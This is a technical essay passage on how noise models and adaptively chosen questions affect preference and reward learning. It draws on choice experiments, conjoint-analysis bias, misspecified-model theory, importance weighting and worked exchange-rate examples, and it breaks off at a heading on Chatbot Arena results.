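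The table gives half of the pairs. The third column shows the predictions of a logistic rule with β = 0.155 per pixel, a value chosen to match the data.

| Difference (pixels) | Picked the longer line | Logistic rule | Chose indifference when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 53.9% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 57.7% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 9 | 80.4% | 80.1% | 13.8% |
| 15 | 91.0% | 91.1% | 9.0% |
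| 30 | 98.6% | 99.1% | 2.1% |

A single value of β fits the forced choices well except at the smallest difference, where people did no better than chance. The shortfall of 4 percentage points is about twice the standard error expected from 565 independent answers, so it is only weak evidence of a threshold. People could also have thresholds of different sizes that don't show up in the averages, because pooling many sharp steps produces a smooth curve.

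The indifference answers are evidence against a sharp threshold that stays fixed for each person. Participants chose indifference at least once in 518 of the 1,356 sets of five identical trials, but all five times in only three sets. The "About Equal" model allows for this inconsistency. Matching the 18.6% at one pixel requires δ ≈ 0.38 on the scale of βΔ, well below the value of 1 in the robot simulations. With that δ, the model predicts about 12% at 9 pixels and 6% at 15 pixels, somewhat less than the observed rates. However, participants had little reason to express indifference, since they knew that one line always paid more.

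### Repeated choices between lotteries

Because preferences, unlike lengths, have no correct answer, economists look for noise in them by asking the same question more than once. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students ten pairs of lotteries. In the first part of the experiment, each pair came up three times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. One randomly selected choice from the two parts counted for payment.

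With distant repetitions, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% with repetitions in a row. Nearly all the changes came in the four "hard" pairs, in which neither lottery was clearly better. With distant repetitions, between 39% and 51% of students were inconsistent on each hard pair, compared with at most 3% on each "easy" pair. The students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to have a coin flip decide, and 29% did so at least once.

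Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that most of the inconsistency was deliberate. When they asked students why they had changed their answers to consecutive repetitions, most said they wanted to hedge or diversify. They also found that differences in expected utility did little to predict inconsistency once they accounted for the hard and easy categories. This would be a serious problem for the logistic rule, which attributes errors to small reward differences and treats repeated answers as independent. A person who picks A once and B once as a hedge is not making an error, and the second answer depends on the first.

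Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025). They point out that the hard pairs had very small utility differences, the easy pairs had large ones and none fell in between, so the categories already accounted for the effect of utility. In a new experiment, they used 20 pairs to estimate each person's utility function and another 37 to test it, most of them with intermediate differences. People were less consistent the closer they were to indifference, as the logistic rule predicts.

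Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also ran experiments on deliberate coin flips. When they halved all the payoffs, the options became closer in value and people chose a free coin flip more often. When the flip cost money, people took it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 participants never did. Some people like to randomise, but the new experiments give good reason to treat most inconsistency near a tie as noise that grows as the gap in value shrinks.

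People can be willing to randomise over a wide range of values. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) offered participants a choice between a sure sum and a lottery paying $20 or nothing with equal chances. For each sum, participants could choose either option or set the probability of receiving each one. On average, they mixed the two for every sum between $5.30 and $11.90. When they had to choose one option outright, the sum at which they switched from the lottery to the sure payment was, on average, around the middle of this range. Forced answers can therefore locate a tie without showing how unsure people are around it.

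### When the noise depends on the question

One pair in the first lottery experiment shows that a small difference in value does not always produce noisy answers. One option paid 17 tokens for certain and the other paid 17 or 18 with equal chances, an average difference of half a token (2.5 cents). Only 6% of students changed their answer across distant repetitions, compared with 39% on a hard pair with an average difference of 7.25 tokens. The first pair involves no trade-off because the second option is at least as good in every outcome. As learning proceeds, choosing questions by information gain increasingly leads to difficult trade-offs between very different options. A β estimated from a mixture of ordinary questions may therefore be too high for the questions that an adaptive learner selects.

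Related evidence comes from market research, where researchers design sets of questions for statistical efficiency, meaning how precisely the answers would reveal preferences if the noise stayed constant. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) reports 44 experiments on two product categories, which varied the number of attributes and the differences between their levels. People answered less consistently as the designs became more efficient. This held regardless of the number of attributes and remained significant after allowing for differences in preferences.

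These designs were fixed rather than adaptive, but the same trade-off would reduce the benefit of carefully selected questions. Information near a tie scales with β², so a question that lowers a person's β by 30% yields about half the information calculated with a constant β. A design that looks more efficient under a constant β could therefore be less efficient in practice.

Choice researchers sometimes model the noise as well as the preferences. In *Difficult Choices*, Marsh and Phillips (2012) call it potentially unrealistic to assume equal error variance for all people and alternatives, and they let observed variables affect the reliability of each choice. However, Davis, Burton and Kragt use five choice experiments to show that analysts who allow noise to differ between respondents can still conclude that preferences are the same when they are not.

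A recent proposal for active learning makes the noise depend on the options themselves. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, represent a person's ideal item as a point in space and assume that the person prefers whichever option is nearer. Let D_A and D_B be the squared distances from the ideal to the two options. The usual model in this setting is

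P(A) = σ(k(D_B − D_A))

With a constant k, it favours questions about options that are very far apart. Existing alternatives shrink k as the distance between the options grows. The new "confidence-aware" model instead gives the person's judgement of each option an error proportional to that option's squared distance from the ideal:

P(A) = σ((D_B − D_A) / (σ₀√(D_A² + D_B²)))

Here σ₀ is a constant that sets the overall noise. With σ₀ = 0.5, a person picks the nearer option 71% of the time when the squared distances are 1 and 2, but only 54% of the time when they are 9 and 10. The usual model with k = 1 predicts 73% in both cases because the squared distances differ by the same amount. In the new model with σ₀ = 0.5, the person never picks the nearer option more than 88% of the time, even if it is exactly ideal, so the model allows for errors on easy questions.

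The change affects which questions the learner asks, but the learner still asks about predicted ties. The method of Nadagouda and colleagues places the midpoint between the two options at its current best estimate of the person's ideal, so the predicted answer is an even split. It separates the options along the direction of greatest uncertainty, but only by a moderate distance. Under the linear model with constant β, by contrast, doubling the differences between tied options always increases the approximate information gain.

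Nadagouda and colleagues justify the moderate distance by arguing that people give unreliable answers when options are nearly identical or entirely dissimilar. The 17-or-18-token lottery is an exception, because its options were nearly identical but the numbers were on the screen and one option was plainly at least as good. Two robot movements with an equally small difference in reward may look the same to the person watching. A realistic noise model would therefore need to account for how visible a difference is as well as how large.

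## What statistics says about adaptively chosen data and wrong models

In adaptive questioning, errors in earlier answers can influence later questions. Market researchers have argued over whether this biases the results even when the noise model is correct, though the disagreement is largely about what counts as bias. When the noise model is wrong, the choice of questions can change the learner's estimate no matter how many answers it collects.

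### The winner's curse in market research

Adaptive conjoint analysis is a survey method that estimates how much each feature of a product is worth to a customer. Each question shows two products whose estimated values are as close as possible, a rule that market researchers call utility balance. Respondents rate how strongly they prefer one product to the other. In 2001 the method accounted for 37% of Sawtooth Software's sales.

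*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) argues that choosing the pair with the smallest estimated difference in value inflates a survey's estimated weights. An estimate can be small because the true difference is small, or because errors in earlier answers have pulled it down. On average, the true difference for the selected pair is therefore larger than the estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

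Their simplest example has two features with true weights of 30 and 20, and each rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. The first question compares a product with only the first feature to one with only the second, so the average answer is 10. The second question asks directly about whichever feature now looks less valuable, and the other weight is calculated from the two answers.

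1. In 69% of surveys, the first answer is positive and the second feature looks less valuable. The survey measures that feature without bias, then adds the first answer to get the weight of the first feature. Positive answers average about 20 instead of 10, so this weight comes out at about 40 instead of 30.
2. In the other 31%, the first answer is negative. The survey measures the first feature without bias and subtracts the first answer, which averages about −13. The weight of the second feature comes out at about 43 instead of 20.

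Averaged over all surveys, both weights are too high by about 7. That is 23% of the larger weight but 35% of the smaller one, so the ratio of the weights is wrong as well as their scale.

Hauser and Toubia then simulated 1,000 respondents who shared the same ten weights, from 10 to 100, and answered 20 adaptive questions each. The estimates were 18.1% too high for the smallest weight and 11.6% too high for the largest. The estimated importance of price was also too high, so the best feature's estimated value was $142 instead of $150. When the researchers kept the same balanced questions but drew new response errors, the bias disappeared, so it came from the link between errors and later questions rather than from the questions themselves.

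Hauser and Toubia also compared real respondents who had been randomly assigned to answer either adaptive questions (80 people) or a fixed set (88 people) about laptop bags. After 16 questions, the average weights were 42% larger in the adaptive group. Hauser and Toubia call this comparison only suggestive, because the groups contained different people and the answers were noisy. The gap also far exceeds the 12% to 18% bias in their simulations, and it varied by feature. The weight on the bag's size was 38.2 in the adaptive group and 7.3 in the fixed group, while the weight on a logo was lower in the adaptive group, at 18.4 compared with 24.3. Part of the gap may come from another effect that earlier researchers had proposed, in which people who see only close pairs stretch their answers to fill the rating scale.

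These results concern ratings. If every rating is equally noisy, a near tie is no more informative than any other pair, and balancing the pairs reduced statistical efficiency by 26.5% in simulation. With choices, near ties can be more informative, as the factor p(1 − p) shows. Hauser and Toubia tested one adaptive method for choice questions on 200 simulated respondents, who each answered 16 questions by choosing among four products. The errors did not differ significantly from those under fixed questions, for small or large weights. Hauser and Toubia concluded that adaptive choice questions do not appear to be biased.

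### The reply from the likelihood principle

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that an analyst can ignore how an adaptive survey selected its questions. They relied on the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information in the data about a model's parameters is in the likelihood function. This function gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the parameters. For an adaptive questionnaire, it is a product with two factors for each question:

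P(question | earlier questions and answers) × P(answer | question, w)

The first factor does not depend on the weights w, because the learner selects the question using only what it has already seen. It therefore multiplies every candidate reward's likelihood by the same number and cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities. In the car example, a passenger's choice of trip A over trip B raises the probability of "hurried" from 50% to 73%, whether the car selected those trips by information gain or by tossing a coin.

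This is consistent with the winner's curse calculation. Hauser and Toubia average the estimates over many repetitions of the survey with the true weights fixed, while a Bayesian asks which weights are plausible given the observed answers. If passengers' weights follow the car's starting distribution and the car's noise model is correct, then the car is right in 73% of the cases where it reports a 73% probability, whatever rule selects the questions. An estimator can therefore be biased for particular true weights even when the Bayesian probabilities are accurate across people.

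The reply holds only under certain conditions. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* concludes that the selection is harmless when the likelihood properly accounts for how the data arose. A survey can meet this requirement if its starting point does not depend on the respondent's preferences and the analysis uses all the data. The analysis of the simulation with 1,000 respondents did not use all the data. According to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*, the respondents' initial ratings of each feature helped select the questions, but the estimates left those ratings out.

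The reply also depends on a correct likelihood, which another of Hauser and Toubia's simulations lacked. They gave respondents different weights, then pooled all the answers in a single regression that assumed everyone's weights were the same. The average estimate was 41% too low. The survey had tended to ask people directly about features they cared little about, and the pooled model could not represent this. When Hauser and Toubia kept the questions but drew new respondents, the shortfall disappeared.

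A wrong noise model breaks the same condition. The factor for selecting the question still cancels, but the factor for the answer is wrong by an amount that can vary between questions. The choice of questions then determines which of these errors affect the result.

### Where a learner with a wrong model ends up

Statisticians measure the gap between a true probability and a predicted one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a person picks the first option with probability P and the model predicts Q, the divergence for that question is

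P ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

The divergence is zero when the predicted probability equals the true one and positive otherwise. If the true probability is 73% and the model predicts 88%, it is about 0.08 nats.

As answers accumulate, a learner with a wrong model settles on the parameters that minimise this divergence, averaged over the questions it asks. Robert Berk proved a Bayesian version of this result in 1966, and Halbert White gave a version for maximum likelihood in 1982. *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (Bach, 2006) extended it to questions drawn from changing distributions, for a family of models that includes the logistic rule. The parameters the learner settles on generally depend on those distributions, but Bach identifies two exceptions, when the model is correct and when the learner reweights the answers to undo the selection.

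The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a problem that Tang and colleagues use in their experiments. The true relationship is the parabola y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², but the learner fits a straight line. The situations that matter are spread evenly from x = −4 to x = 4. With normally distributed noise of constant size, minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the squared error. The table shows which line the learner reaches with unlimited data.

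| Where the learner measures | Line it learns | Mean squared error from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from −4 to 4 | 2x − 1.67 | 5.7 |
| Only at −4 and 4 | 2x − 7 | 34.1 |
| Only very close to 0 | 2x + 1 | 12.8 |
| Only at −2.31 and 2.31 | 2x − 1.67 | 5.7 |

Choosing measurements by information gain would lead to the second row. Under the straight-line model, the learner is always most uncertain about the height of the line at one end of the range, so it keeps measuring at the ends. Its error is six times as large as with evenly spread measurements, and more data cannot reduce it. In the middle of the range, at x = 0, the line is 8 units too low.

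The fourth row shows that an unusual set of questions can be harmless. The learner measures at only two points but still reaches the best possible line. The result depends on how the model's errors at the selected points combine, and here they happen to balance.

If the learner's performance is measured by average divergence on everyday questions, then with unlimited answers, everyday questions give the best possible result by definition, and adaptive questions can at most match it. Adaptive questions can still do better when answers are scarce, or when performance is measured differently, such as by how often the learned reward picks the better option.

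The theory has a gap when an adaptive learner uses a wrong model. Bach's result for wrong models assumes that earlier answers do not affect the questions. His proof for questions that depend on the current estimate covers only correct models, although he was working on an extension. With a wrong model, the query distribution may keep changing as the estimate changes, so there may be no single distribution to average over.

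### Reweighting the answers

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the questions a learner trains on and the situations in which people use the result, while the relationship between questions and answers stays the same. Adaptive selection creates such a shift on purpose. The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's contribution by

how often the question comes up in use / how often the learner asks it

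Answers to over-represented questions then count for less. With enough data, the learner reaches the same limit as if it had drawn its questions from everyday situations.

*Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) tested this correction by fitting a quadratic curve to 100 noisy measurements. The true curve was quadratic in one version of the problem and also contained a small or a larger cubic term in the other two. The designed measurements could spread up to 2.5 times as widely as the everyday ones, into regions where a missing cubic term matters more. The table gives the average error over 100 runs, multiplied by 1,000.

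| Method | Correct model | Slightly wrong model | Clearly wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed measurements, no weights | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
| Designed measurements, importance weights | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |
| Everyday measurements, no weights | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |

When the model was correct, the unweighted design had about half the error of everyday measurements. Adding a cubic term so small that the two curves look almost the same reversed the ranking. With the larger term, the unweighted design's error was 44 times that of everyday measurements, though it varied widely between runs. Sugiyama's method chose the whole distribution of measurement points before seeing any answers, so this damage did not come from errors in early answers influencing later questions.

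The results were milder on eight data sets that were more realistic. The weighted design beat everyday sampling on all eight. The unweighted design was no better than everyday sampling on five, but beat the weighted design on the other three, where Sugiyama suspected the model was almost correct.

Weighting increases variance, which is why the weighted design had about 50% more error than the unweighted one when the model was correct. The increase is larger when the two sets of questions are less alike. Suppose near ties make up 10% of a passenger's everyday choices, but the car makes them 90% of its questions. Each answer to a near tie then gets a weight of 1/9, and each answer to a clearer choice a weight of 9. Of 100 answers, the ten about clearer choices carry 90% of the total weight. By the usual approximation, the weighted sample is only about as precise as 12 equally weighted answers.

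Bach therefore limited the variance of the weights and had his algorithm choose a compromise between full weights and none. He tested it on simulated classification problems with up to 100 labelled points. Three common selection rules, including one that picks the point with the most uncertain prediction, did worse than random selection and converged to the wrong estimate. Bach's algorithm did better than random selection, and the version that selected new points without importance weights outperformed the fully weighted one.

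In his analysis, the most useful points to label lay close to the boundary where the model predicts an even split, the counterpart of a tie. But along some stretches of that boundary, a new label was expected to make the predictions worse. A rule that treats all even splits as equally valuable cannot avoid those stretches.

A learner can also draw some of its questions at random. *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression* (Sugiyama, 2006) describes a two-stage method by Kanamori and Shimodaira that estimates bias and variance from a first, random batch, then optimises the remaining questions. In theory, it finds the best distribution for those remaining questions even if the model is completely wrong. However, the learner may learn less per question from the random batch, and Sugiyama's own one-stage method did better in his experiments.

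### When removing the bias helps

Importance weights require every candidate question to have some chance of selection. Ordinary information gain does not provide this, because the learner always takes the question with the highest score. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, suggest turning the scores into probabilities, or occasionally picking a question at random. For a learner that draws M questions from a pool of N without repeating any, they give the m-th answer the weight

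v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the learner selected that question. If all the remaining questions are equally likely, every weight is 1. Suppose the learner will ask 20 questions from a pool of 100. A first question that it selected with probability 5%, five times the uniform rate, gets a weight of 0.35. One that it selected with probability 0.2% gets a weight of 4.2.

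In linear regression, these weights improved the fit, so that a line fitted to a few actively chosen points nearly matched the line fitted to the whole pool. In neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained to classify images of digits and clothing, the weights made little difference to the predictions or slightly worsened them, even where the weights also reduced the variance of the estimated error.

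Farquhar and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing two biases. A flexible network overfits, so its error is lower on the training data than on new data. Active selection favours unusual and difficult examples, which raises the error on the training data. In a neural network the two biases partly cancel, so removing one means the other is no longer offset. A straight line barely overfits, so it has little overfitting bias for the selection bias to cancel.

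A linear reward with a handful of weights resembles the straight line, since every answer affects the reward of every option. Correcting for selection is therefore more promising for a linear reward than for a large neural network, although the experiments did not involve human preferences. Even a perfect correction would leave the noise model wrong, so the car would learn the reward that best fits everyday choices under that model, which may still differ from the passenger's actual reward.

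### Giving every answer less weight

Some researchers instead reduce the learner's trust in its model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) calls information gain particularly fragile because it relies on the assumed likelihood twice. The paper treats the choice of question as a game against an opponent who can make the true process differ from the model, up to a fixed average divergence. The learner looks for questions that remain informative in the worst case.

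The corresponding version of Bayes' rule raises the probability of each answer to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the passenger's first choice of trip A would increase the car's probability of "hurried" from 50% to 62% instead of 73%. As α approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary information gain, and as α approaches 0, the expected information gain from any question approaches 0. The designer has to choose α in advance by judging how far to trust the model.

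This discount protects against overconfidence more than against convergence to the wrong reward. If the questions stay the same, raising every likelihood to the same power doesn't change the best-fitting parameters, so the learner reaches the same limit more slowly. The discount can improve that limit only if it changes which questions the learner asks.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) goes further by replacing the likelihood with a different measure of fit, which can change the limit itself. In its experiments, the method could match ordinary experimental design when the model was correct and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

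### How large the error can become

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on the damage from covariate shift. They assume that at least one of the learner's candidate predictors is within ε of the truth on every question. They then define C as the largest ratio, over all questions, between how often a question comes up in use and how often it comes up in training. For ordinary least squares, the mean squared error in use is at most proportional to

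C × ε² + C × (log of the number of candidates)/n

where n is the number of answers. (The full bound also depends on how certain the guarantee has to be.) The second term shrinks as answers accumulate, but the first does not. Amortila and colleagues call the growth of the first term misspecification amplification. They also prove that the worst case can occur: for some problems, the error stays arbitrarily close to C × ε² even with unlimited data.

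The car that makes near ties 90% of its questions shows how this can happen. Clearer choices make up 90% of everyday trips but only 10% of the questions, so C = 9. Suppose the car must choose between two predictors of the passenger's choice probabilities:

- The first is wrong by 0.1 on every question, so its mean squared error is 0.01 in training and in use.
- The second is exactly right on near ties but wrong by 0.316 on clearer choices. Its mean squared error is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in training, but 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in use.

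The two predictors are equally good in training. If the second were even slightly better there, least squares would select it, and the error on everyday trips would be nine times as large as necessary.

Amortila and colleagues also present a method that avoids this problem and doesn't require knowing which situations will arise in use. It compares two predictors only on questions where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, which must be 3ε or more. Suppose the two predictors' predictions differ by only 0.1 on near ties but by 0.416 on clearer choices, where they err in opposite directions. With ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, the method excludes the near ties and rejects the second predictor because of its large errors on clearer choices. With enough data, the error is at most proportional to ε², whatever the value of C.

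The bound describes the worst case, so a large C does not mean a particular learner will do badly. In the parabola example, measuring only at −2.31 and 2.31 makes C infinite, yet the learner finds the best line. The theorem assumes the training questions are independent draws from a fixed distribution. So it covers a car that asks about too many near ties from the start, but not one whose early mistakes determine its later questions.

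### When two errors cancel

Tang and colleagues built on this bound to explain why the mismatch between questions does not fully determine the error. For a single question, let f* be the true value, f̄ the prediction of the best available model and f̂ the prediction the learner has reached. Their three-part split of the squared error is then

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

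The first part is the model's bias, which no choice of questions can change. The second is the error from limited data. The third, the cross term, is the interaction between the first two.

Suppose a passenger picks trip A with probability 0.70 and the best available model, f̄, predicts 0.75. If the learner predicts 0.80, the three parts are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.005, for a total of 0.01. If it predicts 0.70, the cross term is −0.005 and the total is zero. The total can be zero on one question but not on average over everyday situations, because f̄ is by definition the model with the smallest average error over them. On average, a negative cross term can therefore at most offset the second part.

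Tang and colleagues used this analysis to design two new acquisition scores. The first multiplies information gain by a factor that favours questions that make the training set more like the situations in which the learner will be used. The second also favours questions on which the learner disagrees with an auxiliary model, which is trained to fit the data while making predictions that differ from the learner's. This disagreement is meant to identify questions where the two errors may offset each other.

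They compared the scores with ordinary information gain and with random questions drawn from the situations in use. Each of the three tasks used a deliberately wrong model.

| Task | What the learner assumed | What was true | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a curve | A straight line | A parabola | 10 |
| Locating two signal sources | Background level 0.1, source strength 1 | Background level 0.4, source strength 0.4 | 30 |
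| Timing blood samples after a drug dose | Two rates of absorption | One rate of absorption | 10 |

They ran the curve task 20 times and divided each method's error by the error from random questions. With the correct model, this ratio was 1 for both information gain and the second new score. With the straight-line model, it was above 1 for information gain and below 1 for the new score. This remained true when they added a cubic term, 0.2x³, to the true curve to make the model fit worse, although the new score's advantage shrank. The ratio for information gain also varied widely, so its average is a poor guide to the result of a single run.

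The second new score also had the lowest error in the other two tasks, even though its questions were the least like the situations in use. This supports the claim that asking representative questions is not the only way to limit the error. Sloman and colleagues had already linked the error to the combination of a wrong model and unrepresentative questions, and these tasks show that the mismatch between the questions and the situations in use can be a poor guide to the error on its own.

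The experiments are weaker evidence for cancellation. When the learner fits an unrestricted straight line, the cross term averages exactly zero over the situations in use, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with every other straight line. The new score must therefore succeed in the curve task by making the second part smaller. The models in the other two tasks are nonlinear, so cancellation is possible there, but the lower total error does not show how much it contributed.

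The new scores also need careful tuning. Under some settings, the second score did worse than random questions in both the signal and the drug tasks. The right settings varied between tasks, and Tang and colleagues had no systematic way to choose them in advance. A designer who doesn't know how the noise model is wrong would face the same difficulty.

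## How near-tie queries shift the learned reward

When the noise model is wrong, the reward a learner reaches can depend on the questions it asks, just as the slope of a straight line fitted to a parabola depends on which points are sampled.

### What the fitted reward matches

Pukdee and colleagues prove a version of this for comparisons. Let P be how often people pick the first option in a pair, and Q how often the fitted reward predicts they will. Apart from constants, the loss that a learner minimises when it fits the logistic rule is

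average of D(P, Q) over the pairs compared

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each pair counts in proportion to how often the data include it, whichever option won. The result holds for linear rewards and neural networks, and it identifies the best-fitting reward as the one that minimises this average.

Two learners with the same wrong noise model can settle on different rewards for the same person, no matter how many questions they ask, because they ask about different pairs. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, described the same problem with two laboratories that study one phenomenon but sample it differently, and so publish estimates of different values.

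For a linear reward, the best fit satisfies a simple condition:

average of (P − Q)·x over the questions = 0

When each error in the predicted frequencies is multiplied by the pair's feature difference, the products must sum to zero. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) derive the equivalent condition in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for language models that give every response its own score. The fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular one. They prove that if the logistic rule cannot reproduce people's preferences, some other way of sampling the same responses leads to a different reward.

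Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence in a simulation. They altered a set of logistic preferences so that no reward could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting reward the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was about as close to the best-fitting reward as with the unaltered preferences. But the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 before the alteration.

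### An exchange rate with a flaw near the tie

Suppose a learner wants to know how many units of good A a person values as much as one unit of good B. It offers the person a choice between m units of A and one unit of B. The true exchange rate is 3, so the reward difference, in units of A, is Δ = m − 3. The person picks A with probability σ(2Δ), except when m is between 2.5 and 3.5, where the probability is always 0.7, perhaps because they choose A out of habit when the decision is close.

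The learner assumes the plain logistic rule with β = 2 and estimates only the exchange rate, θ. Because θ enters every question in the same way, the condition for the best fit reduces to matching the overall frequency of A. If the learner spreads its questions evenly from m = 0 to m = 6, it reaches its estimate as follows:

1. Without the habit, the person would pick A in half of the questions, by symmetry. The habit raises the average frequency from 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle sixth of the range, so the overall frequency is 0.5 + 0.2/6, or 53.3%.
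2. A learner with estimate θ predicts an overall frequency of about (6 − θ)/6.
3. The two are equal at θ = 2.8.

A learner that also estimates β reaches almost the same exchange rate, with β at about 1.95. Estimating β does not remove the error because β changes only the steepness of the curve, and the error comes from the curve's shape.

Now suppose the learner always asks at its current estimate, so that m = θ. Maximizing information gain leads to this choice here because the learner is equally uncertain about Δ at every m, which makes the predicted tie the most informative question. The learner predicts that the person will pick A half the time. When θ is between 2.5 and 3.5, the person picks A 70% of the time, so the learner infers that A is worth more than it had estimated and lowers θ. When θ is below 2.5, the person picks A at most 27% of the time, so the learner raises θ, and the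 estimate settles at 2.5.

The error is now 0.5 instead of 0.2. If everyday offers are spread evenly from 0 to 6, the near-tie learner misidentifies the better option in 8.3% of offers, compared with 3.3% for the other learner, so querying near ties amplifies the error.

The drift is slow. After n answers to near ties, one more answer moves the estimate by about 1/n. A learner whose estimate was 3 after 20 questions would need, on average, about 50 more to reach 2.5. A short questionnaire might therefore end before most of the drift occurs.

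### A flaw in the easy questions

Next, suppose the person follows the logistic rule except when m is between 4 and 6, where they pick A 10 percentage points less often than the rule predicts, perhaps because they suspect a catch in generous offers. With evenly spread questions, the overall frequency of A falls to 46.7% and the learner estimates an exchange rate of 3.2. The near-tie learner soon stops asking about generous offers and settles at the correct value, 3.

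The table adds some intermediate cases. Each entry is the exchange rate that the learner reaches with unlimited answers.

| Offers the learner asks about | Habit of picking A near the tie | Suspicion of generous offers |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 6 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Evenly from 2 to 4 | 2.73 | 3.00 |
| Evenly from 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| Always at the current estimate | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Evenly from 4 to 6 | 3.00 | 3.83 |

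When the questions cover the whole rise of the curve, the shift in the estimate equals the area between the person's curve and the logistic one. A gap of 0.2 over one unit and a gap of 0.1 over two units therefore both shift it by 0.2. When the questions cover a narrower range, the estimate depends more on the mismatch within that range. A learner that asked only about generous offers would be wrong by 0.83 with the suspicious person and exactly right with the habitual one.

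### Where near-tie questions lead

The near-tie learner finds the point where the person's choices cross 50%. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) gives a general reason. Uncertainty sampling asks about the cases whose predicted answer is least certain, and this moves the learner towards a low zero-one loss, which is the share of answers it predicts wrongly. Ordinary fitting also penalises predictions that pick the right answer with the wrong probability. Mussmann and Liang offer this to explain why uncertainty sampling sometimes reaches better parameters than training on all the data.

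For the person with the habit, an estimate of 2.5 predicts answers better than 2.8. With evenly spread offers, it is correct about two percentage points more often, and it also predicts better than the true rate of 3. Calling 2.5 an error therefore depends on outside knowledge that picking A in close decisions is a habit and not a sign of what the person values. If the person did want A in those cases, 2.5 would be correct and the spread questions would have caused the larger error.

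Uncertainty sampling can also converge to different parameters from different starting points. Suppose the person has an indifference threshold and flips a coin whenever m is between 2.5 and 3.5. Evenly spread questions give an exchange rate of exactly 3, because that range is symmetrical around 3. But a near-tie learner whose estimate is anywhere in the range gets the even split its model predicts. The nth answer moves its estimate up or down by about 1/n, so later answers soon have little effect. If the estimate is 2.7 after 50 questions, all later answers together will typically move it by only about 0.14 while it stays in that range.

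A standard check for a wrong model fails on such data. Hjort suggests comparing the variance that the logistic model predicts for each answer with the squared gap between the answer, coded 0 or 1, and its predicted probability. The two should agree when the model is correct. At a predicted tie, the variance is ½ × ½, or ¼, and the squared gap is also ¼, whichever option the person picks. A learner that asks only at predicted ties would therefore pass this check with any respondent.

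### Errors that cancel until the learner selects

One person may have both flaws, picking A too often near the tie and too seldom when the offer is generous. With evenly spread questions, the two areas cancel and the learner estimates exactly 3, but it still settles at 2.5 with near-tie questions. A designer who tested the noise model only on evenly spread questions would see the correct exchange rate and might conclude that the model was safe.

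Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a formula for this effect. They study language models that stand in for human raters. Let p* be how often people pick the first response in a pair and q how often the judge does. The judge's error is δ = q − p*. (This δ is unrelated to the indifference threshold.) Reference data follow a distribution ν, the learner's selected questions follow a distribution ξ, and ω is how many times more often a pair comes up under ξ than under ν. With X for the feature difference, the error that affects the learned reward is b = E[δX], the average of the judge's error times the feature difference. Changing the questions changes it to

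b_ξ = b_ν + E_ν[(ω − 1)δX]

The second term can be large even when b_ν is zero. In the exchange-rate example, let the combined person be the judge. The unknown weight is the value of B, and X = −1 in every question because only the second option contains a unit of B. Suppose the learner replaces questions from 0 to 6 with questions from 2.5 to 3.5:

- In the middle sixth, ω = 6 and δ averages 0.2, so the term gains 5 × 0.2 × (−1) × 1/6 = −0.167.
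- Among the generous offers, a third of the reference data, ω = 0 and δ = −0.1. The term gains (−1) × (−0.1) × (−1) × 1/3 = −0.033.

The total shift is −0.2. Most of it comes from asking more questions about near ties, but a sixth comes from dropping the questions whose errors had offset the errors on near ties.

Du and colleagues convert b_ξ into a change in the reward by dividing it by H_ξ (a matrix when there are several features), which measures how strongly the predicted choices on the selected questions respond to the weights. Here H_ξ is about 0.44, so the estimate falls by about 0.46, to the 2.54 in the table. An error unrelated to the features moves the reward very little, however large it is. In one of their simulations, two judge errors of equal overall size had very different effects because only one was aligned with the reward.

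Calibration does not remove the problem. A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of being picked, people pick that response 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. The judge's errors can cancel within each such group and still correlate with a feature. Even when they do not, selecting a different set of pairs can stop the errors from canceling.

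### The Chatbot Arena results

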